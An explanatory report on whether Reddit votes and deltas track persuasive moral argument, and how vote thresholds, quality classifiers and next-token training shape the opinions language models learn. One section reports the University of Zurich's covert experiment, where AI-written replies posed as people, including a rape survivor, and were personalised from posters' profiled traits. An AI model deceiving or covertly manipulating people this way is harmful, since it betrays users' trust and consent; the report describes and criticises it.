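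Wei and colleagues also compared scores and deltas directly. Of the comments that earned a delta, 78.7% scored above the median of their thread. Scores and deltas are therefore related, but a high-scoring comment may still be unlikely to earn a delta. If two comments in a 200-comment thread earn deltas, at least 98 of the 100 comments above the median earn none. Timing may also explain part of the relation, since early comments do better on both measures, and some readers may upvote a comment because they see that it has earned a delta.

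Research on other forums shows that the best comments don't always get the highest scores. In online mental health communities, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) reports that the earliest comments were of lower quality but received more upvotes. Early comments have more time to collect votes, but the real votes favoured them even more than in a simulation where voters arrived evenly over time and chose at random among the comments already posted. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that readers of online news preferred shorter, simpler and more positive comments, and authors with many followers. Replies that earn deltas, by contrast, tend to be long. A careful argument about abortion could therefore persuade the few people who read it to the end and still get fewer votes than a short, cheerful comment, at least on sites whose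 voters resemble those news readers.

### Rated impact on Kialo

Kialo avoids some of these problems because its users rate an argument's impact at a particular point in a debate. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 controversial topics, with about 242,000 impact votes, for *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*. One debate was about whether torture is an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. Users mostly rated the objection that it is wrong to harm a defenceless person "very high impact". They mostly rated a claim supporting that objection, about state actors harming people without due process, "no impact" or "low impact".

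Raters often disagreed. Even after the researchers merged the five levels into three, only about half of the claims with five or more votes had more than 60% of those votes on one level. The researchers studied only these 7,386 claims, so their results describe claims on which most raters agreed.

Identical claims sometimes received different ratings in different debates. To measure how much context matters, the researchers trained BERT, a language model that is now long outdated, to predict the merged levels. It scored 51.5 out of 100 when it saw only the claim and 56.0 when it also saw the three claims before it. Claims also tended to have more impact when they responded to a high-impact claim. This could mean that good lines of argument tend to stay good, or that raters carry a favourable impression from one claim to the next.

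*Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021), a later study of Kialo, found that whether a claim supported or opposed the one above it had little influence on its rated impact. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests raters don't simply reward support or opposition. But they could still be favoring their own opinions. A rater who opposes torture could give high marks to every claim on that side of the debate, which would include both supporting and opposing claims.

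### What changes minds on moral topics

People may hold moral views more firmly than opinions on other topics. In *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, Priniski and Horne (2018) compared social and moral topics with all others in 500 of the subreddit's top threads, which held more than 100,000 comments. They describe moral beliefs as hard to change, but their results are more mixed. Threads on social and moral topics had about 12% fewer comments with deltas, with a plausible range from 24% fewer to 2% more, so there may be no difference per thread. These threads also had about 30% more comments, which makes deltas roughly a third rarer per comment. However, a poster who has already changed their mind has less reason to award more deltas, however many comments arrive.

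The researchers also counted links and statistical terms as signs of evidence. Social and moral threads contained about 28% more links, roughly as expected from their greater length. In both kinds of thread, deltas were more common where more comments contained links. Counts for whole threads can't show that the linked evidence persuaded anyone, but in the comparisons of individual replies, links were also associated with success. A link is a crude sign of evidence, since it may lead to a medical study or a cartoon.

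Papakonstantinou and Horne (2023), in *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView*, compared members of the deltaboard, a ranking of those with the most deltas, with members who were equally active but less persuasive. The top persuaders gave more external evidence, wrote longer comments, had more back-and-forth with others and used less informal language. They also relied more on moral reasoning, so appeals to right and wrong don't seem to make comments less persuasive on this forum. Their comments were more likely to overlap in meaning with the original post. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that winners use different words, because a reply can address exactly what the poster said and still bring in new vocabulary.

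*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) lets readers compare deltas with scores for different kinds of argument. Na and DeDeo sorted about 1,500 words and phrases into six patterns, based on which ones tend to occur together in 5.8 million r/ChangeMyView replies. They checked how comments dominated by each pattern fared on r/ChangeMyView and on Less Wrong, which has votes but no deltas. The table gives their results for moral discussions, as differences from the average comment on the topic. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

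| Pattern | Chance of a delta | Score, r/ChangeMyView | Score, Less Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ("completely irrelevant") | −14.5%* | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Definitions ("distinction between") | −20.3%* | −0.12* | −0.19* |
| Deduction ("can't prove") | −1.1% | −0.13* | −0.22* |
| Causes and examples ("mainly because") | +18.5%* | +0.15* | 0.00 |
| Probability ("more likely") | +8.5% | −0.01 | −0.30* |
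| Personal experience ("never felt") | +8.9%* | +0.10* | +0.61* |

On r/ChangeMyView, votes and deltas mostly go to the same kinds of argument, and those that use causes and examples do best on both. Deduction is an exception, since it lowers a comment's score somewhat but hardly affects its chance of a delta. The effects are small in absolute terms. About 1.2% of comments in these discussions earned a delta, so a relative increase of 18.5% brings the figure to 1.4%. The average score was 2.17, and no pattern changed it by more than 0.15.

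On Less Wrong, whose members pride themselves on careful reasoning, personal experience raised scores in moral discussions far more than any other pattern. Testimony can be good evidence on a moral question, such as a nurse's account of how patients die. It is also pleasant to read and hard to refute, and a vote count doesn't show which of these reasons led people to upvote it. Across all topics on r/ChangeMyView, members who argued impersonally and concretely were the most successful at earning deltas. But Na and DeDeo's method detects typical wording, and a comment full of "therefore" and "necessarily true" may still be badly reasoned.

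### The reputation of the person arguing

The number of deltas someone has earned appears next to their username on r/ChangeMyView, so posters may respond to the reputation as well as the argument. *Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) tested this in a randomised experiment from December 2020 to March 2021. With the moderators' consent, the researchers hid the number for half of 19,965 challengers who had at least one delta, and compared how often each half persuaded posters.

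| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the number on persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | None detected |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | Up 1.2 percentage points (84%) |
| 40 or more | 229 | Down 2.3 percentage points (41%) |

The percentages look large because deltas are rare. They imply that hiding the number raised the middle group's success rate from about 1.4% to 2.6% and lowered the top group's from about 5.7% to 3.3%. Even without its badge, the top group did better than the middle group, which suggests that its members really were more persuasive. The badge helped challengers with 100 or more deltas most when they wrote long replies. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters use reputation as a shortcut when an argument takes effort to follow.

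It is less clear why a middling number should do harm. Posters may have noticed it without being impressed. The researchers drew the boundaries between the three groups after seeing how the effect varied, and they estimated the two effects from about a thousand people, so the exact size of each is uncertain. But the experiment gives good reason to think that a delta partly reflects who is arguing. It didn't measure scores, though voters saw the same badges as posters did.

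### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winner, usually within minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

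The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, randomly assigning each post one of three kinds of reply, and measured how often each kind earned a delta. They excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Based on the post alone | 16.8% |
| Also based on the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
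| Ordinary members' direct replies, for comparison | 2.7% |

The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, so voters liked the replies too. The comparison with people is weaker than the one among the three kinds of AI reply, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI challengers. The AI replies came early, which usually helps, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for timing. The model trained on past winners did worse than the other two systems. It was a single model, whereas the others combined three, so the training may not be the reason. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that imitating comments with deltas is enough to make a model persuasive.

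The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Members had not consented to take part, and the subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts had falsely claimed to be people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and many people objected to the profiling of posters from their past comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Reddit condemned it and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish the full results, so outsiders can't check how much the deleted posts affected the figures.

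### How to read a high score

A high score on r/ChangeMyView is weak evidence that a comment is persuasive. Scores are more useful for comparing comments posted in the same thread at about the same time than comments from different threads, where audience size can affect scores more than any other factor. A low score is even weaker evidence that a comment is unpersuasive, since a late comment may have had almost no readers.

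It is harder to tell whether high-scoring comments are well argued, because deltas and impact ratings are themselves reactions from readers. None of these studies compared votes with trained judges' assessments of whether moral arguments were valid and accurate. The links between scores and features such as relevance, originality and concrete examples suggest that voters reward some aspects of good argument, but they could reward the same aspects in a fluent argument that rests on a false premise.

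Even on r/ChangeMyView, we can't tell how much of a comment's score reflects mere agreement. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, so the top replies to a post in favour of assisted dying will nearly all argue against some of it. Their scores rank them against each other but don't show whether the same voters would have rewarded an equally good defence. In a community with a settled moral view, both sides compete for the same votes, and it is safer to read a high score as a sign that readers agreed with the comment. If a developer treats scores from all of Reddit as a single measure of quality, a preference model trained on them would learn from a mixture of these cases.

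## How votes decide what enters a training corpus

Models rarely see a comment's score during training, because developers usually keep the text and drop the number. Scores can still affect what a model learns when developers use them to select training text. Some developers apply a vote threshold to links or comments. Others use highly voted answers as examples for a program that filters the rest of the web, including pages that nobody has voted on. Developers also rewrite forum threads into new training text, which makes the influence of votes harder to trace. Comment sections on other websites also enter training corpora through general web crawls, where rules about Reddit scores don't apply.

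### Vote thresholds

The best-known early vote threshold applied to links rather than comments. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described WebText, the corpus they used to train the language model GPT-2. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least 3. About 45 million links yielded slightly more than 8 million documents after cleaning and deduplication. They took the score as a sign that other users found the link interesting, educational or just funny.

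GPT-2 therefore learned from the linked pages, not from the discussions beneath the links. People who upvote a link to an article about abortion don't necessarily endorse the article, since people also share articles to mock them. A link can also reach a score of 3 with only two voters besides the person who posted it. The content of WebText probably depended more on what Reddit users linked to than on how they voted.

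Later developers applied the same number to comments. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, described an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, about 3% of which came from Reddit. They started from an archive of posts and comments that ran to March 2023 and applied these rules:

| Rule | Comments | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | 3 | None |
| Minimum length | 500 characters | 400 characters |
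| Maximum length | 40,000 characters | 40,000 characters |

According to the corpus's datasheet, the 500-character minimum applies to posts too. The researchers also dropped text deleted by its author, removed by moderators or labeled "over 18", along with everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or sexually explicit. That list probably included r/The_Donald. Leaving out a community that large could affect the mix of political and moral opinion in the corpus more than the vote threshold does.

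Soldaini and colleagues justified the threshold by saying that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread and to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. These are reasonable grounds for cleaning a corpus, but much moral argument has the same traits. Someone who objects to a popular comment has to reply beneath it, where fewer people read and vote. In Wei and colleagues' r/ChangeMyView threads, Dolma's threshold would have removed at least the 42% of comments that scored one.

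Posts had no minimum score, so a long post defending the death penalty could enter the corpus however many people downvoted it. An equally long comment making the same case needed a score of at least 3.

The length rule may have changed the moral content even more than the votes did. The minimum of 500 characters is roughly 90 words, so it excludes an AITA comment that reads "NTA, it's your wedding" even if thousands of people upvote it. The verdicts that remain are longer and come with reasons. A model trained on Dolma would therefore have seen a much smaller share of AITA's verdicts than a visitor to the site, and people who write long comments may judge differently from those who write short ones.

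Dolma also separated comments from their discussions. The researchers trained small test models on three versions of the Reddit data: one with every post and comment as its own document, one with comments from a thread joined into a dialogue, and one with whole threads. The models trained on separate documents did best on general tests of language and reasoning. The researchers suspected that the artificial formatting of the joined versions hurt performance. Because the comments are separated, the training text may include "That's exactly why it should be illegal" with no sign of what "it" is or how many people agreed.

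Developers can also select comments without using votes. For OPT, a language model released in 2022, Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which reduced the Reddit dataset by 66%. People who agree tend to stop replying sooner than people who disagree, so this rule may have favoured disputes, whereas a vote threshold favours comments that readers liked.

### What a threshold does to a divided forum

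An invented example shows how much a threshold can change the balance of opinion. Suppose that 60% of a forum's members accept assisted dying for people who are not terminally ill, and 40% reject it. They write 1,000 comments, 600 in favour and 400 against. Ten randomly chosen members vote on each comment, and a developer keeps every comment with at least six upvotes. This matches Dolma's threshold, because six upvotes and four downvotes, plus the author's own vote, give a score of 3.

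First, suppose that all ten voters upvote every comment on their own side and downvote the rest. Each voter then has a 60% chance of upvoting a comment in favour. The chance of six or more upvotes is 63%, so about 380 of the 600 comments in favour survive. For a comment against, each voter has a 40% chance of upvoting, and the chance of six or more upvotes is only 17%, so about 66 of the 400 survive. The majority's share of the comments rises from 60% to 85%, although nobody has changed their mind and the developer has no preference between the sides.

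The table compares this with two milder kinds of voting.

| How members vote | Comments in favour that survive | Comments against that survive | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by side | 380 of 600 | 66 of 400 | 85% |
| Half by side, half up or down at random | 303 of 600 | 105 of 400 | 74% |
| Upvote their own side, never downvote | 599 of 600 | 381 of 400 | 61% |

In the second row, half the voters ignore which side a comment takes and are equally likely to vote up or down. The chance of an upvote is then 55% for a comment in favour and 45% for one against. Even this small difference raises the majority from 60% to 74%.

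The last row keeps the minimum score of 3 but has members skip the comments they disagree with. A comment then needs only two upvotes from ten readers, and nearly every comment on either side gets them, so the threshold barely changes the balance. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how often people downvote opponents. Since the vast majority of Reddit's votes are upvotes, 85% is probably far too high for a typical thread, though it may be closer for a bitter one.

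When people vote by side, more voters make the problem worse. With 100 votes on each comment instead of ten, the same minimum score would leave the majority with about 99% of the surviving comments, because minority comments would rarely pass by luck, as they sometimes do with fewer voters.

The example covers one forum, but a corpus draws on thousands. Suppose a second forum of the same size has the opposite majority, with 60% against. After the strictest kind of voting, one forum's surviving comments are 85% in favour and the other's are 85% against, so the corpus is still evenly split. But it has lost most of the dissenting comments from each forum, such as those by members of a religious community who accept assisted dying. A threshold makes the whole corpus more one-sided only if the communities that lean one way write more of the text, or if their members downvote more freely.

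No one seems to have classified the stances of Reddit comments on a moral question before and after a filter like Dolma's, which would measure the filter's effect directly. The old archive would make this possible. Its original distributor, Pushshift, no longer offers the files, but unofficial copies still circulate.

### Filters trained on upvoted answers

A vote threshold can only sort text that people have voted on. Most of a modern corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and these pages have no comparable scores. Developers instead train a program called a quality classifier on examples of good and ordinary text, then use it to rate every page. If the good examples come from a voted forum, the votes indirectly influence which pages from across the web enter the corpus.

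For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. Because votes on links had helped decide what entered WebText, they became part of a general standard for web text.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a more influential filter in *DataComp-LM*. They trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary ones, which were random web pages. About half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with AI-written answers. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if several were tied. They kept a pair only if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments.

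They then trained a classifier with fastText, a program fast enough to process billions of pages. The classifier learns which words and pairs of adjacent words are more common in the good examples, and uses this to estimate the probability that a new page belongs with them. The researchers kept the 10% of pages with the highest probabilities.

The classifier rates a page by its wording, without any votes on that page or information about whether it is true. Suppose a medical website has a page headed "Why do some countries allow assisted dying?" with a plain explanation below, and a newspaper reports on a parliamentary vote about the same subject. The medical page uses more of the wording found in answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, so it is more likely to enter the corpus. Two pages in the same style, one defending assisted dying and one attacking it, should get similar ratings, because they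 share most of their words.

Choosing only the highest-scoring answer is stricter than applying a threshold. If a thread in the divided forum has six comments in favour and four against, and ten people vote on each comment according to their own side, the top comment comes from the majority more than nine times in ten. This matters less on r/ExplainLikeImFive, where most questions ask how something works, than it would on a forum for moral debate. But when someone asks why people disagree about abortion, only the answer readers liked best becomes a training example.

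Li and colleagues chose these examples because they led to better models. In one comparison, models trained on the filtered pages averaged 41.0 on a set of 22 language tasks. The average was 37.5 when the good examples imitated GPT-3's and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, an open corpus modelled on WebText. Upvoted answers, combined with AI-written ones, were therefore better examples than the pages behind upvoted links. These comparisons changed the source of the good examples, so they don't show how much the votes contributed. Researchers could test this by training the same classifier on randomly chosen answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive and comparing the pages it keeps with those the original kept.

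"Quality" here means usefulness for such tests. The researchers also found that human judgments of quality were of limited help in identifying good training data. A filter can therefore do very well by its developers' standard and still change the mix of moral opinions in ways nobody has checked.

Other developers have adopted the filter or its examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the classifier with a second one trained partly on text that a language model rated as educational. Li and colleagues list the corpus Nemotron-CC and the model OLMo 2 among later projects that built on their benchmark or their methods.

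For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new classifier, again using r/ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes 2.5 as examples of good text and adding two collections of chatbot conversations. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, including politics, religion, and crime and law, then used the classifier to rank the pages within each topic. They discarded the lowest 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A page in the top 5% of its topic could count several times as much as one in the middle. They used the same ratings to select the ordinary web pages for midtraining, which made up more than a fifth of that stage.

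Ranking within topics protects moral subjects to some extent, since a page about euthanasia isn't ranked against a page about physics. But the developers also set the size of each topic, and they did this without using votes. They used small models to predict which mixture would do best on their tests. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and software, which left less room for other topics.

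### Whose writing the filters favour

Audits of these classifiers suggest that they respond strongly to format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the DataComp-LM classifier and examined pages with extreme ratings. Many pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being good were well written and informative. The study suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and perhaps anything else not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. This happened partly because its ordinary examples were random web pages, many of which are good.

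*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) similarly notes that the good examples are mainly instructions and answers rather than encyclopedic or book-like prose. Document length can also affect a classifier's ratings. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), which trained its own fastText classifier, found that the software adds a hidden marker to the end of every document. If the classifier associates that marker with good or bad text, it will rate short documents too high or too low. The paper removed this effect by setting the marker's weight to zero.

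A filter that selects answers over articles might give the model more confident-sounding text about contested moral questions, without favouring either side. News reports on abortion usually quote both sides, and philosophical essays often discuss objections at length, while a short answer tends to commit to one view. This is a guess based on format, and a good explanatory answer can also set out both positions fairly.

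A filter can also favour some people's writing over others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a classifier like GPT-3's, using books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit as its examples of high-quality text. They applied it to articles from high school newspapers across the United States. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated and urban area. Its ratings also did not correspond to other reasonable standards, such as a news source's factual reliability or a book's literary acclaim.

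The study measured where writing came from, not the moral views it expressed. Still, urban and rural Americans differ on abortion and other contested questions, so a filter could change the balance of views without detecting any of them. The effect may be modest. Suppose that half of the pages come from urban writers, 60% of whom accept some practice, and half from rural writers, 40% of whom accept it. If the filter keeps twice as many urban pages as rural ones, the share of pages by writers who accept the practice rises from 50% to about 53%. Partisan voting caused a much larger change in the divided forum example. The DataComp-LM classifier also uses different examples from GPT-3's, so it may not favor the same pages.

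### Threads rewritten as quiz questions

Olmo 3's pretraining data, unlike Dolma, has no separate Reddit source. Its midtraining data includes a dataset called Reddit To Flashcards, which accounts for 5.9 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. To build it, Ettinger and colleagues selected "academically-relevant subreddits" and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn pairs of posts and comments into multiple-choice questions in seven formats.

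*Olmo 3* does not list the subreddits or give a minimum score in its description of the dataset. "Academically relevant" suggests communities about subjects such as history or biology, and probably excludes AITA. The choice of subreddits and the rewriting clearly affected what entered the dataset. Votes may also have affected which comments the developers used, but the description gives no reason to think so.

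Little of a moral debate can remain after this treatment. The mix contains about 101 million of these documents, averaging 58 tokens each, including the question and the possible answers. That is enough to ask which philosopher defended a position, but not to argue for it. A thread in a philosophy community about whether eating meat is wrong might typically become a question about which theory judges actions only by their consequences. The model would learn a fact about moral philosophy, but not how the commenters were split.

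A stance could still enter the data through a question that assumes it. "Why is factory farming wrong?" has a correct option only for someone who accepts that it is wrong. The answer marked correct then depends on the rewriting model, which may or may not follow the comment. The developers have released the data, so readers can check how often this happens, perhaps starting with a search for terms such as "abortion" and "euthanasia".

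The developers included the dataset to improve exam performance. In a trial, they replaced half of the web text in a 10-billion-token training run with these questions. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 55.6 to 58.8, while the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 22.4 to 21.2. Results like these are why developers now often turn forum text into exercises before training a model on it. The amount of Reddit text in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of how much forum argument it contains.

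### What is known about closed models

The most widely used models come from companies that publish little about their training data. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what several developers had disclosed by early 2024. OpenAI had mentioned data from the internet and third-party providers for GPT-4. Google had listed web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversational data for PaLM 2, without naming the sources of the conversations. Soldaini and colleagues reported knowing "next to nothing" about the data behind Anthropic's Claude. A reader cannot tell from any of these accounts whether the company filtered forum comments by score.

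Google and OpenAI have access to Reddit's votes through their licensing deals. They receive content through Reddit's programming interface, which delivers a comment's score along with its text. They could therefore exclude comments below a certain score, train a quality classifier on popular answers, or ignore the scores. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at $203 million in total, over two to three years. The deals with Google and OpenAI also cover the display of Reddit content in their products, so the payments alone don't show how much of the text they used for training.

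In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, accusing it of training Claude on Reddit content without a licence. According to the complaint, Anthropic's software had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. Even if they are true, the number of visits doesn't show which comments entered a training corpus, or whether their scores affected the selection.

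In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms it accused of collecting Reddit content from Google's search results. That case mainly concerns text that a system looks up while answering a question. An assistant with a search tool can find a highly voted comment on assisted dying and repeat its argument, even if the underlying model never trained on it. Researchers who want to know what a closed model absorbed from forums therefore need to test it with search turned off.

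## What a model learns from a thread that disagrees

When a training corpus includes both sides of a thread about assisted dying, pretraining teaches the model how probable each continuation is. After a question that divides people, more than one answer should get some probability. Whether users see both answers depends partly on how software picks words from those probabilities and partly on which community's writing the question resembles.

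### The next-token objective

A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model to make L smaller.

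In the strictest version of the divided forum example, 85% of the comments that passed the vote threshold accepted assisted dying for people who are not terminally ill. Suppose the resulting corpus contains the question "Is it acceptable?" many times, followed by "Yes" in 85% of cases and "No" in 15%. If the model assigns probability q to "Yes" and 1 − q to "No", its average loss on the answer is −0.85 log q − 0.15 log(1 − q).

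| Probability the model gives "Yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's share in the corpus. A model that is almost certain of the majority answer has a slightly higher loss than one that gives both answers equal probability, because its loss is large each time "No" appears.

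The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, split the loss after a given context into a part that the model can't change and a part that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The second part is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly, so the best possible model reproduces the conditional distribution of the text, meaning how often each token follows each context.

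Real models only approximate this, because their data, training and size are limited. Saunshi and colleagues also show that a model may be unable to match the distribution exactly if it summarises each context in fewer numbers than there are words in its vocabulary, as nearly all models do. The "true" probabilities are those of the corpus, so if a vote threshold has turned a 60/40 split on the forum into 85/15 in the corpus, a perfect model will learn 85/15.

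Training might still favour some answers for other reasons, for example because they are true or easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

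When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% when the errors were random. Opposing views on assisted dying are each fairly coherent, so they resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, and a model would probably learn both roughly in proportion to how often each appears. But the analogy is loose. With a different kind of false rule, models somewhat favored the correct solutions, and the models tested were very small by current standards.

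### From probabilities to answers

To produce an answer, software has to choose a token from the model's probabilities, and most software has a setting for this called temperature. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, which describes a language model of the same name, give the usual formula. The model computes a number xᵢ for every token i, and the probability of choosing that token at temperature T is

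pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 1, the software chooses tokens with the probabilities the model learned. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the 85/15 corpus, the squares are 0.7225 and 0.0225, so the majority answer gets 97% and the minority answer 3%. The formula doesn't work at 0, so the software takes the most probable token. The table shows how often each one-word answer would appear if the model had learned its corpus perfectly.

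| Temperature | Corpus split 60/40 | Corpus split 85/15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 40% | 85% / 15% |
| 0.5 | 69% / 31% | 97% / 3% |
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

At a temperature of 0, a model's answers look the same whether it learned a narrow majority or a near-consensus. This narrowing happens after training, and the model's probabilities still include the minority answer. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned from a divided forum should therefore read those probabilities directly or collect many answers at a temperature of 1.

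Low temperatures suit factual questions. Keskar and colleagues note that a well-trained model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" gives most of the probability to Canberra but a little to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. Sampling from these probabilities would occasionally produce a wrong answer. A low temperature also suppresses the 15% on the minority answer about assisted dying, even though that answer isn't an error of this kind.

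Longer answers are less predictable. The software picks them token by token, and the first few words often settle the stance, since almost everything that follows "Yes, because" argues in favour. The most common wording can also belong to the smaller side. Suppose 30% of comments begin with "Yes", 30% with "Absolutely" and 40% with "No". At temperature 0, the answer will begin with "No", even though 60% of the comments are in favour.

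### How wording selects a community

The conditional distribution depends on everything that comes before the answer, including clues about who is likely to be writing. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study this in a simplified setting where each document comes from one of several sources and each source has its own word frequencies. The best prediction of the next word is a weighted average over the sources:

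q(next word | context) = Σ_z γ(z | context) · p_z(next word)

Here p_z is the word distribution of source z, and γ is the probability that the context came from that source.

Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from two forums. In the first, 85% of comments accept assisted dying, and in the second, 85% reject it. If nothing in the question points to either forum, the best prediction is an even split. Now suppose the question mentions a "parish", a word that expresses no view on assisted dying but is four times as common in the second forum as in the first. The probability that the text comes from the second forum rises to 80%, and the probability of an answer in favour falls to 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 29%. A second neutral word with the same ratio, perhaps "deacon", would lower it to 19%.

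In this setting, the number of words needed to identify a source grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources. Going from 100 sources to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of words needed. The calculation doesn't apply exactly to real text, where words depend on one another, but it helps explain why a few words can change a model's answer so much.

Cagnetta and Christensen also found that when there were many sources, small models first learned a general method, predicting the next word from how often each word had already appeared in the context. They learned the individual sources only after seeing much more text. Something similar might happen with a small forum that contributes little to a corpus. Given a prompt in that forum's style, a model could repeat the forum's vocabulary without having learned what its members think about abortion.

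Developers can also label sources explicitly. Keskar and colleagues placed a code at the start of each training sequence to show where the text came from, and their data included posts from 45 subreddits. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the finished model continued with a complaint about a jerk under the code "Relationships" and a threatened lawsuit over a pool under the code "Legal". The code "Opinion" corresponds to r/ChangeMyView, according to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text. Unusually, the subreddit data also included each post's score, so the model could have learned how popular posts differ from unpopular ones.

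In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a more recent model, with three billion parameters, on comments from ten large subreddits about city life, labelling each comment with its subreddit in the instructions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The labelled version reached 38.3, compared with 45.1 for a version trained on pooled comments without labels. A simple classifier could also identify which subreddit a generated reply was imitating, with a score 2.6 times chance. These measures mostly reflect topic and style. Ghaffari and colleagues didn't test whether the model took the stances common in each subreddit.

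Other researchers have measured stances, though on political questions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) assigned models a political persona in the prompt and then had them answer a political questionnaire. Right-authoritarian personas moved every model's answers in the intended direction. Left-libertarian personas did the same for all models with at least 70 billion parameters, but some smaller models gave mixed answers on economic questions.

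The reasons given for a position can matter even when the position stays the same. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with four language models for five turns. A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state has overreached. By the last turn, the models accepted 37% of arguments for conservative positions when they came from left-wing users, but only 11% when they came from radical right-wing users. The tested models included post-trained assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining caused this sensitivity to framing.

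A model's answer to a plain question, with no persona or subreddit name, still reflects the sources it was trained on and should not be taken as the model's own opinion. In Cagnetta and Christensen's setting, a prediction made with no context is the average of the sources. In a real corpus, sources that contribute more text count for more in that average, and even a short question gives some context. "Is assisted dying wrong?" probably appears in student essays, religious advice pages and poll reports as well as in forum titles. A base model's answer will resemble what tends to follow the question in those places, which may not match the majority view of the public or of any forum. A family quarrel that begins "AITA for" gives more specific context, because the phrase points to one subreddit without naming the site.

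### Training on one community's text

If models learn conditional distributions, further training on one community's text should move a model's answers towards that community. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues tested this in *CommunityLM* (2022) by training one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by Republican users and another on the same number by Democratic users. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed.

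The two copies differed as expected, but each assigned probability to conflicting opinions. After the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most probable next words included "liar" at 3.0%, "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%. The Democratic model gave "hero" 10.4%.

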